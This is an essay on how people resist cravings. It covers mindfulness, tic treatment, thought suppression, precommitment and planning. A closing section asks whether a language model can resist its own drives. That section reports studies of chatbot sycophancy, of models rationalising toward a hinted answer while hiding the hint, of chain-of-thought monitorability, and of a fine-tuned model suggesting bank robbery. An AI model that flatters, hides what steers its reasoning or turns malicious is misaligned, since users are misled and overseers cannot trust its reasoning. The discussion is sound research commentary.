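Some people who give in to an urge don't try to resist it. For *Self-control failure scenarios in daily life* (2018), Veilleux, Hill and colleagues asked 229 Americans to describe recent lapses, including the goal and the temptation. One person had baked chocolate chip cookies, meant to eat two or three, and eaten about six. Asked whether they had tried to resist, they said no, because the cookies tasted too good. This person could describe the temptation clearly, at least afterwards, but had lacked the motivation to resist it.

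Hofmann and colleagues also found that people who scored high on a self-control questionnaire tried to resist desires less often than others. They had weaker desires and fewer conflicts. Wenzel (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, cites this as evidence that such people aren't necessarily better at resisting in the moment. Part of the explanation may be that they avoid temptation.

### Watching a craving rise and fall

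The psychologist Alan Marlatt taught people with addictions to observe an urge as a wave that will rise, peak and pass, without acting on it or fighting it. He called this urge surfing. It is one of several treatments based on mindfulness, which means paying attention to present experience without judging it.

Urge surfing could work by weakening the craving, or by making people less likely to smoke when they have one. Bowen and Marlatt measured both in *Surfing the urge* (2009). They recruited 123 student smokers who were interested in changing their smoking. They showed the students things that trigger an urge to smoke, and randomly assigned them to get either brief instructions in urge surfing or no instructions. The two groups' urges did not differ significantly, but the urge surfers smoked fewer cigarettes over the following week.

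This fits the idea that mindfulness weakens the link between an automatic attraction and what people do about it. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Surfing the urge*, Ostafin and Marlatt (2008) found that automatic attraction to alcohol was less closely related to hazardous drinking among people who were more accepting of their own experiences. But they didn't assign anyone to be accepting, so another difference between these people could explain the result.

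Bowen and Marlatt's control group was given no technique, so the benefit may have come from having some technique rather than from noticing the urge. UC San Diego's *Riding the Wave, Surfing the Urge* describes an experiment with a better comparison, in which smokers used either urge surfing or suppression during exposure to smoking cues. Both groups were smoking less a week later. In Murphy's master's thesis on alcohol, *An Experimental Examination of Mindfulness as a Strategy for Coping with Cravings*, the people who distracted themselves reported the largest falls in craving, ahead of the urge surfers.

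Garrison and colleagues (2020) tested what mindfulness adds to keeping track of a craving. All 325 smokers in their trial used a phone app that repeatedly asked about their cravings and smoking. For 143 of them, the app also taught mindfulness. Six months later, 9.8% of the mindfulness group and 12.1% of the others had not smoked for a week, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had cut down and reported weaker cravings. The check-ins may have helped, but every smoker did them, so the trial had no comparison group without them.

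Garrison and colleagues did find that the strength of people's cravings was less closely correlated with the number of cigarettes they smoked in the mindfulness group (0.32) than in the other group (0.54). A weaker correlation isn't necessarily an improvement, because someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day whether or not she craves them also has no link between craving and smoking.

Some earlier trials looked much more promising. Brewer and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 88 smokers to mindfulness training or a standard course for quitting. Seventeen weeks after the start, 31% of the mindfulness group were abstinent, compared with 6% of the standard group. But Jackson and colleagues (2022), in a Cochrane review of 21 trials, found no clear benefit. People who got mindfulness training were 0.99 times as likely to quit as people who got other treatment of similar intensity. The 95%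 confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.67 to 1.46, so the trials don't rule out a useful effect or a harmful one.

There is some evidence that watching a craving can change what people do about it for a week or so, but little that it helps them quit more than another treatment would.

### Thinking about a craving, or naming it

Kober, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2010), in *Prefrontal–striatal pathway underlies cognitive regulation of craving*, scanned smokers' brains while they looked at pictures of cigarettes and appetising food. The smokers thought either about the immediate pleasure of consuming what they saw or about the long-term harm. Live Science's *Smokers' Brains Can Control Cravings* reports that the 21 smokers reduced their cravings for both cigarettes and food by about a third.

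When the smokers thought about harm, activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex and fell in the ventral striatum, a region that earlier studies had associated with craving. The fall in the ventral striatum statistically accounted for the relationship between prefrontal activity and reported craving. This is consistent with the prefrontal cortex reducing activity in the ventral striatum, though the scans can't establish that one caused the other.

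Nickel‐Grenke, Wüllhorst and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of Craving*, replicated the main result with 68 male smokers. They had half of the men put a hand in ice water first, to see whether stress would make cravings harder to control, but found no difference between the groups. Among the other half, thinking about harm lowered craving by 1.71 standard deviations compared with thinking about pleasure, a very large effect.

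Some of this difference may come from thoughts of pleasure raising craving. More importantly, the men knew about their craving in both conditions, since they had to rate it after every picture. The conditions differed in what the men thought about. The experiment therefore shows that people can influence a craving once they have noticed it, but not whether noticing it helps. The men also had no cigarette to turn down, and some may have reported less craving because they knew what the researchers expected.

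Westbrook and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing noticing. In a brain scanner, 47 smokers who wanted to quit viewed smoking pictures either passively or with mindful attention to their own reactions. Mindful attention lowered their reported craving and activity in one craving-related region. In Bowen and Marlatt's study, by contrast, urge surfing didn't significantly reduce urges. Mindful attention may have worked better in the scanner because the smokers had the instruction fresh in their minds for every picture.

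Putting a feeling into words is a simpler way to recognise it. Lieberman and colleagues (2007) showed 30 people pictures of emotional faces. The amygdala, which helps detect threats, was less active when people chose a word for the emotion, such as "angry", than when they chose a name that matched the pictured person's sex. The participants were naming other people's emotions, though, which may not be the same as recognising their own.

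Kircanski and colleagues (2012) had 88 people with a fear of spiders approach a live tarantula. One group described their fear aloud, and the others described the spider in a less threatening way, talked about something else, or said nothing. A week later, the people who had named their fear didn't report being less afraid than the other groups, but they sweated less near a tarantula and went slightly closer to it, although the difference in distance was statistically weak.

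Nook and colleagues (2021) found that people who named their reaction to an upsetting picture before trying to reduce it were worse at doing so, whether they tried to reinterpret the picture or to accept how they felt. Naming a feeling may fix people's interpretation of it and so make it harder to change. If the same is true of cravings, a smoker who tells herself "this is a craving" might find it harder to see the cigarette differently, but the experiments did not test whether people could resist cigarettes.

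### What tic treatment adds

A tic is a sudden, repeated movement or sound, such as a hard blink or a cough. People with Tourette syndrome have many of them. They often feel an uncomfortable urge just before a tic and can usually hold the tic back for a while, but they don't notice every one. Tics are therefore a better test than smoking of whether awareness helps, because there is more room to increase awareness. Tics are also frequent enough to show a change in a single child, whereas the effect of recognition on Sripada's addict could take thousands of urges to detect.

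Nathan Azrin and Gregory Nunn introduced habit reversal treatment in 1973. It begins with awareness training, in which a person with a tic describes it in detail and practises spotting it and the signs that come before it. She then learns a competing response, a movement that is hard to make at the same time as the tic. For a blinking tic, she might hold her eyelids open whenever she feels the urge to blink. Many versions also include social support, in which a parent or friend praises her for using the response and reminds her when she forgets.

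The package as a whole works fairly well. Black (2017) describes a randomised trial in which 126 children received either ten weeks of a treatment based on habit reversal or a comparison therapy. About 53% of the first group and 19% of the second were much improved. The comparison therapy included education about tics, so general knowledge about the condition doesn't explain the difference. *Behavioral Intervention Effectively Controls Tics in Many Children with Tourette Syndrome*, the US National Institute of Mental Health's account of the trial, explains that the first group learned to watch for early signs of their own tics. But they also learned competing responses, so the trial can't show whether noticing those signs helped on its own.

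To separate them, Woods, Miltenberger and Lumley (1996), in *Sequential application of major habit-reversal components to treat motor tics in children*, gave four children the parts of the treatment in stages. They began with awareness training alone, and later stages added self-monitoring, in which a child records each tic, then social support, and finally the competing response. They started treatment at different times for different children, which is called a multiple-baseline design. If each child's tics fall only when that child's treatment starts, a coincidence is unlikely.

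One of the four children improved with awareness training alone, and another with awareness training and self-monitoring. The other two needed awareness training, social support and a competing response together. Self-monitoring is largely a way of noticing more tics, so noticing seems to have been enough for two of the four.

Four children are too few to show how often awareness would be enough. The last two children had already practised noticing their tics when they tried a competing response, so the study also can't show how well they would have done without that practice. A fair test of this is hard to imagine, because a child who doesn't notice an urge can't respond to it with a competing movement.

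*Habit reversal* (1995), a review of earlier research, concluded that awareness training and the competing response were the two essential components of the treatment. Black agrees that they are probably the only essential ones, and cites the study of four children. In one of the earlier studies, Miltenberger and colleagues (1985) found that a short version with only these two components worked about as well as the full treatment. This supports leaving out the other components, but it doesn't show that awareness training would work alone. Awareness training may be "essential" only because the competing response can't begin without it.

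Several reports describe awareness training working on its own. In *Awareness training in the treatment of head and facial tics* (1987), it greatly reduced one young adult's head and facial tics, which were still at low levels eight months later. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, describes a later case in which all of a boy's tics decreased after awareness training without the rest of the treatment package. The site also mentions a 2017 study by Spieler and Miltenberger, in which awareness training reduced verbal fillers such as "um" in college students' speeches.

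These cases show that noticing can be enough for some people, but not how often, since researchers are more likely to write up a case that went well. Tics also come and go on their own, although the 1987 study guarded against this by treating the two kinds of tic at different times.

Awareness training might work for at least three reasons, and only the first is clearly a case of recognition giving someone control. The person may already be able to hold back a tic and need only to notice that one is coming, which is the missing condition on Wilson and Brekke's list. Or she may be embarrassed when a tic is pointed out, so that each one now has an unpleasant consequence. Or she may benefit from a therapist's attention and from expecting to improve.

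To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a comparison group that got equal attention from a therapist without learning to notice tics. Piacentini (1997), in *A Controlled Comparison of Habit Reversal and Awareness-Training for Children and Adolescents*, proposed a different comparison, with 30 children randomly assigned to awareness training or full habit reversal. He expected habit reversal to be slightly better, but thought awareness training might suit younger children because it is easier to learn. Such a trial could show what the competing response adds to awareness, but not what awareness does on its own, because there would be no untreated group and the children in the awareness group would also earn rewards for recording their tics.

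Attention to a tic doesn't always reduce it. Brandt and colleagues (2015) found that people with Tourette syndrome had more tics when they watched themselves on a screen. However, *Introduction to Behavioral Interventions for Tic Disorders* (2023), a presentation from the International OCD Foundation, reports no evidence that attention to tics during therapy does harm. It adds that parents generally learn to ignore the tics and attend to how well the child is doing the exercises. These findings may be compatible, because a child in therapy looks for the urge so that she can stop the tic, whereas the people in front of the screen only had to watch. If so, awareness is useful when the person can use it to resist the tic.

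### Trying not to think about it

A person who notices a craving may try to put it out of her mind. Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1987) asked students to spend five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. They rang it more than once a minute on average. When the researchers then told them to think of a white bear, they did so more often than students who had been free to do so from the start. This later increase is called the rebound effect.

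Wegner explained his results by proposing that suppression uses two processes. One is a deliberate search for something else to think about. The other is an automatic check for whether the unwanted thought has come back, which requires keeping some representation of the thought active. On this theory, when a person is tired or busy, the search weakens but the checking continues, so watching for the thought helps bring it back.

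Later research supports the rebound effect more strongly than the idea that suppression backfires immediately. Abramowitz and colleagues (2001) combined controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound, but no general increase in the thought while people were suppressing it. Wang and colleagues (2020) also found a rebound in their meta-analysis, but they found an immediate increase only when people were also doing another demanding mental task, as Wegner's theory predicts.

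Erskine and colleagues (2010) tested whether suppressing thoughts affects smoking as well as thinking. They asked 85 smokers to record their cigarettes for three weeks. During the second week, one group tried not to think about smoking, another tried to think about it, and a third got no such instruction. The people suppressing their thoughts smoked less than the others that week, so the technique would have seemed to them to be working, but they smoked more than the others the week after.

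Tics seem to be different, since the IOCDF reports that they rarely rebound after people suppress them. Wegner's theory may explain this, because watching for a thought involves partly thinking it, but people can watch for a blink without partly blinking. A smoker may therefore do better trying not to light the cigarette than trying not to think about it.

### Insight in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists have often hoped that patients would get better by understanding where their problems come from. Sigmund Freud, who is largely responsible for this hope, warned against a simple version of it in his 1910 essay on "wild" psychoanalysis. The essay describes a woman who came to him after a young doctor had made her anxiety worse by telling her that it came from a lack of sexual satisfaction.

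Freud wrote that if patients only needed to know about their unconscious, lectures and books could cure them. He said that telling them what they have repressed affects their symptoms about as much as handing out menus in a famine affects hunger. He thought patients repress things because of inner resistances, which the therapist has to overcome. He therefore advised therapists not to tell a patient what he has repressed until he has nearly reached it himself and is attached enough to the therapist not to run away.

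Freud thought insight could help when the patient reached it in the right way. Jennissen and colleagues (2018) combined 22 studies, with a total of 1,112 patients, to test whether insight was related to recovery. They defined insight as understanding the links between past and present experiences, typical relationship patterns, and symptoms. Patients with more insight tended to do better. The correlation was 0.31, a respectable size for psychotherapy research, which means that differences in insight account for about 10% of the differences in outcome (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

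The correlation is compatible with Freud's menu analogy, since most of these patients were getting much more than information. It also doesn't show that insight caused anyone to improve. A patient who becomes less depressed may find it easier to think clearly about her life, so recovery could produce insight. A good relationship with the therapist could produce both. Patients also learn their therapist's explanations, and those who are grateful for feeling better may be more willing to accept them. Measuring insight before the improvement would make it less likely that recovery produced the insight, but it wouldn't rule out the other explanations.

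In a Norwegian trial that came closer to testing cause, Høglend and colleagues randomly assigned 100 patients to a year of weekly therapy, either with or without interpretations of the patient's relationship with the therapist. Johansson and colleagues (2010) found that the interpretations helped patients who had a long history of troubled relationships, and that an increase in insight statistically accounted for this benefit. But the researchers randomly assigned interpretations, not insight, so something else the interpretations changed could have helped these patients.

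The studies in these reviews also measured mostly symptoms and how well patients were coping with life, rather than resistance to an urge. A therapist could reasonably count treatment as a success if a patient came to understand why she drinks, felt less ashamed and got on better with her husband, even if she drank as much as before.

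## How do people use knowledge of their own drives to plan against them?

A woman who learns in therapy why she drinks may get more help from knowing where and when she does it. Suppose Neil is trying to cut down and has noticed that when he goes to the Crown with his colleagues on a Friday, he means to have one beer and has six. By the second beer he is like Sally at the dessert cart, because to stop he would have to oppose what he most wants. On Wednesday he doesn't want a beer, so if he can predict then what he will want on Friday, he can act before he has a desire to oppose.

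### Deciding to drink less

Neil could simply decide on Wednesday to have only one beer. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that strengthened some people's intentions and compared their later behaviour with a control group's. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. So changing people's intentions tends to change what they do, but only about half as much.

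Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, attribute most of the mismatch between intentions and behavior to people who intend to do something and then don't. Some forget. In one experiment they describe, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Others set their goals while calm or well fed and don't allow for how they will feel when aroused or hungry.

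Neil can avoid that last mistake because he knows what happens to him at the Crown. But he has to keep his knowledge up to date, and Sheeran and Webb note that people often avoid checking their own progress because they want to keep thinking well of themselves. Few people keep track of what they eat, for example, and Neil may prefer not to count his beers.

### Staying away from the bar

Impulses tend to grow stronger over time, so it should be easier to deal with them early. Duckworth, Gendler and Gross (2016), in *Situational Strategies for Self-Control*, use this idea to sort self-control strategies by when they take effect. A person can choose a different situation, change the one she is in, direct her attention elsewhere, think about the temptation differently, or suppress her response. Neil could suggest a café instead of the Crown. If he has to go to the Crown, he could sit far from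 the bar. Duckworth and colleagues suspect that people undervalue such measures because they involve so little struggle.

Another argument for staying away came from ego depletion, a theory Levy once relied on, which predicts that an evening of refusing beer would leave Neil with less self-control for anything else. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht report in *Attentional and Motivational Mechanisms of Self-Control* that a meta-analysis of more than 200 published studies seemed to support the theory. Later work found signs that journals had mostly published studies that found the effect, and a large preregistered replication failed to find it. People who are supposedly depleted also do as well as anyone else when they are paid to. Any real effect is probably small, and may be a loss of willingness. The argument from timing doesn't depend on ego depletion.

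Some research on studying, saving and eating finds that acting early works better than resisting temptation in the moment, but other studies find that the two work about equally well. *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* (Seffen, König and Dohle, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 156 German students who wanted to eat less meat. For three weeks, one group got daily tips for arranging situations in advance, such as choosing restaurants with good vegetarian dishes. Another got tips for the moment of temptation, such as thinking about the consequences of eating meat. A third group got both kinds on alternate days, and a fourth got only reminders to fill in the food diary that everyone kept.

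The tips about situations didn't work detectably better than the tips for the moment of temptation. Students who got either kind of tip increased their meat-free meals more than those who got none, but the groups didn't differ clearly in how much meat they ate overall. The students without tips ate about 17 grams less meat per meal than before, perhaps because they had been told to cut down and had to record what they ate.

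This is evidence against a large advantage for acting early, but the researchers recruited fewer than the 252 students they had hoped for, so they could have missed a modest one. They also gave out the tips at random, and a student who never eats in restaurants gains nothing from a tip about choosing one. Neil would instead make a plan for the one place where he knows he gives in.

### Binding oneself and asking for help

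If Neil doubts he will stay away, he can make it harder to drink much when he gets there. He might leave his bank card at home and take only enough cash for one beer, or give a friend fifty pounds to keep if he has a second. Philosophers and economists call this precommitment. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht mention a study in which people controlled themselves better when failing cost them money.

Precommitment requires knowing how your preferences will change. Economists call people who foresee this correctly "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". A naive drinker expects to want one beer on Friday, so he sees no reason to leave his card behind. A person can also be too pessimistic. If Neil would have stopped at one beer anyway, leaving his card behind gains him nothing, and he can't pay for dinner if his colleagues decide to eat.

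Neil could also ask a colleague to walk him to the station at seven. The colleague won't feel Neil's craving, and will still remember the plan when Neil would rather forget it. To ask, Neil has to know his weakness and admit it to somebody.

Other people can also help without being asked. The Association for Psychological Science's *Beyond Willpower* introduces a review by Duckworth, Katherine Milkman and David Laibson, who note that failures of self-control persist even when people recognise them and vow to change. The Association lists cigarette taxes and automatic enrolment in pension plans among the remedies. These measures can work on someone who has never thought about her own habits, so their success is not evidence that recognising a drive helps people resist it.

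### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a situation to a response. *Creating a psychosocial intervention combining growth mindset and implementation intentions (GMII)* gives an example that would suit Neil: if he feels like having alcohol at the bar, then he will ask for a lemonade. Such plans are supposed to bring the situation to mind more easily, so the person is less likely to miss it, and to make the response follow quickly and with little thought. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe this as handing control of the action to the situation.

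If this is right, Neil needs to understand his craving when he writes the plan on Wednesday, but on Friday he only needs to notice that he is tempted.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests of such plans. Their average effects on thoughts, feelings and behaviour ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people strongly wanted to reach the goal.

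The results for alcohol are much less encouraging. *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption* (Cooke, McEwan and Norman, 2022) combined 16 studies and found that if-then plans reduced weekly drinking by 0.14 standard deviations, an effect that faded over time. The plans made no difference to how often people drank heavily in one session, which is Neil's problem. The estimated effect there was −0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.08.

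However, 18 of the 20 comparisons behind that estimate used university students, and the other two used Swiss teenagers. Such plans reduced weekly drinking by 0.38 standard deviations in community samples but by only 0.04 among students. Cooke and colleagues suggest that students may resist the plans because drinking is part of their identity. A plan may do little for people who don't much want to drink less.

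Cooke and colleagues also found a larger effect, 0.34, for a worksheet on which people match tempting situations with ways of handling them. Ordinary if-then plans had an effect of only 0.07 on weekly drinking. The worksheet may work better because it helps people plan for their own weak points. But three of the four worksheet studies recruited from the wider community, where plans worked better in general, so it is hard to tell whether this is the reason.

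### Treating tonight as a test case

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, has a theory of how people can keep a resolution when nobody is holding their bank card. He starts from experiments suggesting that people and other animals discount delayed rewards along a hyperbola:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*).

Here *A* is what the reward would be worth immediately, *D* is the delay, *k* measures impatience, and *V* is what the reward is worth now. Suppose that an evening's drinking is worth 50 to Neil, that a Saturday without a hangover is worth 90 but comes a day later, and that *k* is 1 per day. (These numbers are invented to show how the theory works.)

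| When Neil compares | What he compares | Drinking | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | This Friday | 16.7 | 22.5 |
| Friday, at the bar | This Friday | 50 | 45 |
| Friday, at the bar | This Friday and the next two | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Friday, at the bar | This Friday and the next nine | 68.8 | 76.7 |

On Wednesday, Neil would rather go home on Friday than drink, but he changes his mind once he is at the bar. If he treats three Fridays as a single choice, he prefers going home even at the bar. Grouping the Fridays would never change which option he preferred if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage.

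Neil could also drink tonight and go home on the next two Fridays, which is worth 65.6 to him, more than either of the other plans. Ainslie answers that Neil won't believe he will stick to this plan. Next Friday he will be the same man in the same bar, so if he drinks tonight, he has to expect that he will drink then too. Tonight's choice is therefore a test case for the later ones, and if he drinks, he loses confidence that he will have the sober Saturdays he was counting on.

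John Monterosso supports this with a thought experiment. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette. An angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now, so refusing this cigarette seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, refusing it seems unnecessary. She has a reason to refuse only if her future is still open and she takes this choice as a sign of what she will do later.

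Ainslie's kind of resolve requires self-knowledge. Neil has to recognise tonight's desire as the one he has every Friday and predict his own behaviour from it. If he decides that tonight is special because a colleague is leaving, he compares 50 with 45 and drinks. A clear rule such as "never at the Crown" helps because he can easily tell when he has broken it, whereas with "not too much" he can argue about what counts as too much.

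The theory also explains how a single lapse can do so much damage. Once Neil has given in, going home next Friday no longer persuades him that he will go home on the Fridays after that, so he stops counting those later Fridays and compares only 50 with 45 again. Psychologists who study relapse call this sudden loss of confidence the abstinence violation effect. In an experiment published in 1977, believing they had drunk alcohol made drinkers crave it, whether or not they had drunk any. After a lapse, Neil might decide that he can't go to the Crown without drinking. That would protect his resolve elsewhere, but he would stop trying to resist at the Crown.

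It isn't obvious that a lapse *should* do this. If Neil has gone home on fifty Fridays and got drunk on one, he has good evidence that he usually goes home. Sripada's addict, who resists 99 urges in 100, would likewise be wrong to conclude from one failure that she can't resist. Ainslie thinks people give failures more weight than successes, and he may be right. But if resolve depends on self-prediction, remembering his record accurately might help Neil recover.

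Most of the evidence for the theory is indirect. Reuven Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath had little urge to smoke then, although they had strong urges on other days. This fits Ainslie's view that resolve takes no effort when a person is sure of keeping it. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, reply that such people no longer use resolve but rely on habits formed through earlier resolve.

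Laboratory evidence for the theory is weaker. People became only modestly more patient when they chose between whole series of rewards. In another experiment, 200 adults did a boring task twice, a week apart, and said beforehand how much of it they meant to do and expected to do. They showed little awareness that their first performance would change what they expected of themselves the second time. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they had no resolution to protect. His objection is reasonable, but it leaves the theory resting largely on thought experiments and familiar experience.

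### Do people with good self-control resist better?

Psychologists measure a person's general level of self-control, called trait self-control, by asking whether they agree with statements such as "I am good at resisting temptation". People who score high tend to do better at work, in their relationships and in looking after their health. Hofmann and colleagues' study in Würzburg suggested that these people meet less temptation, whereas the usual explanation for their success had been that they are good at resisting it.

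Wenzel and colleagues reanalysed four datasets in which 559 people had reported their desires during everyday life, on 32,049 occasions in total. People with higher trait self-control reported weaker conflicts between their desires and goals. When a desire did conflict with a goal, they weren't significantly less likely than others to act on it (estimate −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.10). They were more likely to act on desires that didn't conflict with a goal (0.24, 0.10 to 0.39), which the researchers call "strategic indulgence".

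The result about indulgence is shaky. The researchers had already explored it in two of the datasets, and in the other two the association was smaller and not statistically significant. Those two datasets also had far fewer observations, which made the test weaker.

The data also don't show that people with high self-control *avoid* temptation, because the researchers measured only how strong each conflict felt. Someone can have weak conflicts because she stays out of bars, because she has good habits, or because she has never much liked drinking. In the last case, she would score high on self-control because she lacks the drive, not because she controls it. Some experiments that track people's hand movements as they choose between foods suggest another possibility, that people with high self-control settle the conflict sooner. They would then be better at resisting after all, but would do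 it so quickly that they hardly noticed a struggle.

Studies have also found different success rates for resistance. People who resisted usually succeeded in the Würzburg study, but *Willpower is overrated*, a reply to Ainslie, cites another study of everyday life in which they succeeded less than half the time.

### Does a plan just move the struggle?

Zachary Irving and colleagues object in *Will-powered* that planning ahead seems like self-control only because people usually need willpower to carry out their plans. In four experiments, they varied planning and willpower separately. One was based on the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without going to them. Participants' answers implied that planning alone doesn't count as self-control. In the final experiment, their judgments depended on whether the person in the story used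 willpower when she started her plan and when she followed it through.

These findings are about how people use the word "self-control". If Neil leaves his bank card at home without effort and drinks less as a result, most people might deny that he controlled himself, but his knowledge of his craving has still made heavy drinking less likely. Some psychologists use the word more broadly. *On conceptualizing self-control as more than the effortful inhibition of impulses* (2011) defines self-control as advancing a long-term motive when it competes with a short-term one, by whatever means, which would include leaving the card at home.

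The objection identifies a real difficulty for some plans. If Neil plans to go straight home, he still has to say no at six o'clock, when his colleagues urge him to come for just one drink. His plan moves the refusal from nine o'clock to six, which helps only if refusing is easier before he has had a drink than after he has had three. It probably is for most drinkers. But someone who finds it harder to disappoint his friends than to turn down a beer may do better to go with them and leave his card at home.

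## If drives and deliberation share the same weights, what is left to do the resisting?

Neil can make his plans on a day when he doesn't want a beer, but a chatbot that tends to flatter people has no similar time when the tendency is absent. The weights that incline it to praise a bad poem also produce any reasoning it does about whether to praise the poem. People may be able to resist a drive because their minds are divided, as Sripada thinks, but a language model seems to have only one network, and it isn't obvious what in that network could oppose a drive.

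### The pessimist's argument

The case against a model's ever controlling its own drives has four steps:

1. Training gave the weights a tendency to flatter.
2. The same weights produce the model's reasoning, including any judgment that it is flattering someone now.
3. So the model has no separate controller that the training behind the drive left untouched.
4. Whatever pushes the model towards a flattering answer can therefore push its reasoning too, and the reasoning may end up defending the drive.

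If the reasoning concludes that the poem really is brilliant, the model has nothing left to resist.

Training can also spread a fault from a model's answers to its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training only the final answers to score well may also change the chain of thought, because the weights that produce the two partly overlap. Developers who accidentally reward flattery in answers could therefore get reasoning that favours flattery too.

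Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found that reasoning can bend in roughly this way. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint favouring one answer, such as a remark that an expert had chosen it. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted answer and gave reasons for it without mentioning the hint. They call this motivated reasoning. They then trained a probe, a small statistical model, to predict these switches from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The probe did about as well as another language model that read the whole chain of thought.

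This supports step 4, since the hint was influencing the outcome before the reasoning began, and the reasoning hid that influence. But in many cases the models kept their original answers. In two of the three models, another probe could usually identify the answer the hint had favoured from the activations, even when the model hadn't followed the hint. So a network can carry an influence to the end of its reasoning without acting on it.

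### What shared weights leave open

The pessimist's argument shows only that a drive could corrupt the reasoning about it, not that it must. A model uses the same weights to translate French and to add numbers, and it can do one well and the other badly. Abilities that share weights also needn't serve the same end. The same network can compute one signal in favour of praising the poem and another against it, then combine them in later layers.

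Brains mix impulse and control too. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, contain both a pathway that helps start movements and one that helps hold them back. People can still stop themselves from moving, so housing both in the same system doesn't by itself rule out resistance.

A toy model shows what matters instead. Suppose the chance that a chatbot gives a flattering reply is

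P(flattering reply) = σ(*d* − *g*·*r*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Here *d* is the strength of the drive to flatter, and *r* is 1 if the model recognises the drive and 0 if it doesn't. The link from recognition to action has strength *g*, which the model learns in training. If *d* is 2, the results are:

| Strength of the link, *g* | Chance of flattery without recognition | Chance of flattery with recognition |
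|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 62% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |

In every row, the same weights hold both the drive and the link. The model in the first row can recognise its drive perfectly and still flatter people just as often, while the model in the last row mostly stops. They differ in whether training built the link, and any model with *g* above zero passes the with-and-without test.

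Training might not build a link between recognising a drive and resisting it. Developers could teach a model to say "I tend to flatter people" without ever rewarding it for acting differently when it says so. The link could also be negative. If a model had learned from many stories in which people confess a weakness and then indulge it, *g* might be −1, and recognition would raise the chance of flattery to 95%. Even a positive link can be too weak to overcome the drive. With *g* at 4 and *d* at 6, recognition still leaves an 88% chance of flattery.

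The pessimist can restate step 4 as the claim that a drive interferes with *r*. Suppose the drive to flatter keeps the model from recognising it in three cases out of four. Even with *g* at 4, the model's overall chance of flattery is then 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 88%, or 69%. This is a serious worry, but it is about how often recognition fails, which researchers can measure, and it doesn't follow from the weights being shared.

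The toy model also shows why a change in behaviour is hard to interpret. Suppose flattery falls from 88% to 12% after more training. The training may have built a link of strength 4 in a model that now always recognises its drive. Or it may have lowered *d* from 2 to −2, in which case the drive is gone and recognition plays no part. Both changes produce the same rate of flattery, but the with-and-without test could distinguish them.

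*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemma 2 models often seem to reason correctly without acting on it. The models had to choose repeatedly among buttons that paid different amounts on average. A good player tries enough buttons to find the best one, but the models tended to settle on the best of the few they had tried. With ten buttons and 50 turns, even the larger models tried only about 65% of the buttons. Their written reasoning about how to play was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still made the greedy choice, picking the button that had paid best so far.

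The greedy choice is sometimes the right one, so those 64% aren't all mistakes. The models were also reasoning about the buttons, so they failed to act on a judgment about which action was better, and making that judgment didn't require them to recognise their own greed. But Schmied and colleagues then trained the models further on their own written reasoning, rewarding them for the points they earned. The models explored more, and the gap between what they wrote and what they did shrank. So training can strengthen this general kind of link between judgment and action.

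### Can one network keep its dispositions apart?

If a model's dispositions were all entangled, nothing in the network could counteract one without disturbing the rest. Researchers test whether dispositions are separate by looking for directions in the activations. The activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of changes to all of them. Researchers can measure how far a model's activations lie along a direction. They can also steer the model, which means adding the direction to its activations while it runs, and see how its behaviour changes.

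*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that agreeing with a user's mistake, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising a user too much have different directions in a language model's activations. In the early layers, the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. By the middle layers, it had fallen below 0.2. Excessive praise was almost unrelated to either kind of agreement at every depth. Something in the network could therefore counteract false agreement without affecting honest agreement, but only from the middle layers on.

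Researchers at OpenAI found separable directions for something as broad as a whole character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad answer. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand that had become most active after the bad training and tested what each did.

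The most powerful feature was normally active on speech by nasty characters in text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the badly trained versions behave better. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code also almost completely removed the bad behaviour from a model that had learned it from insecure code.

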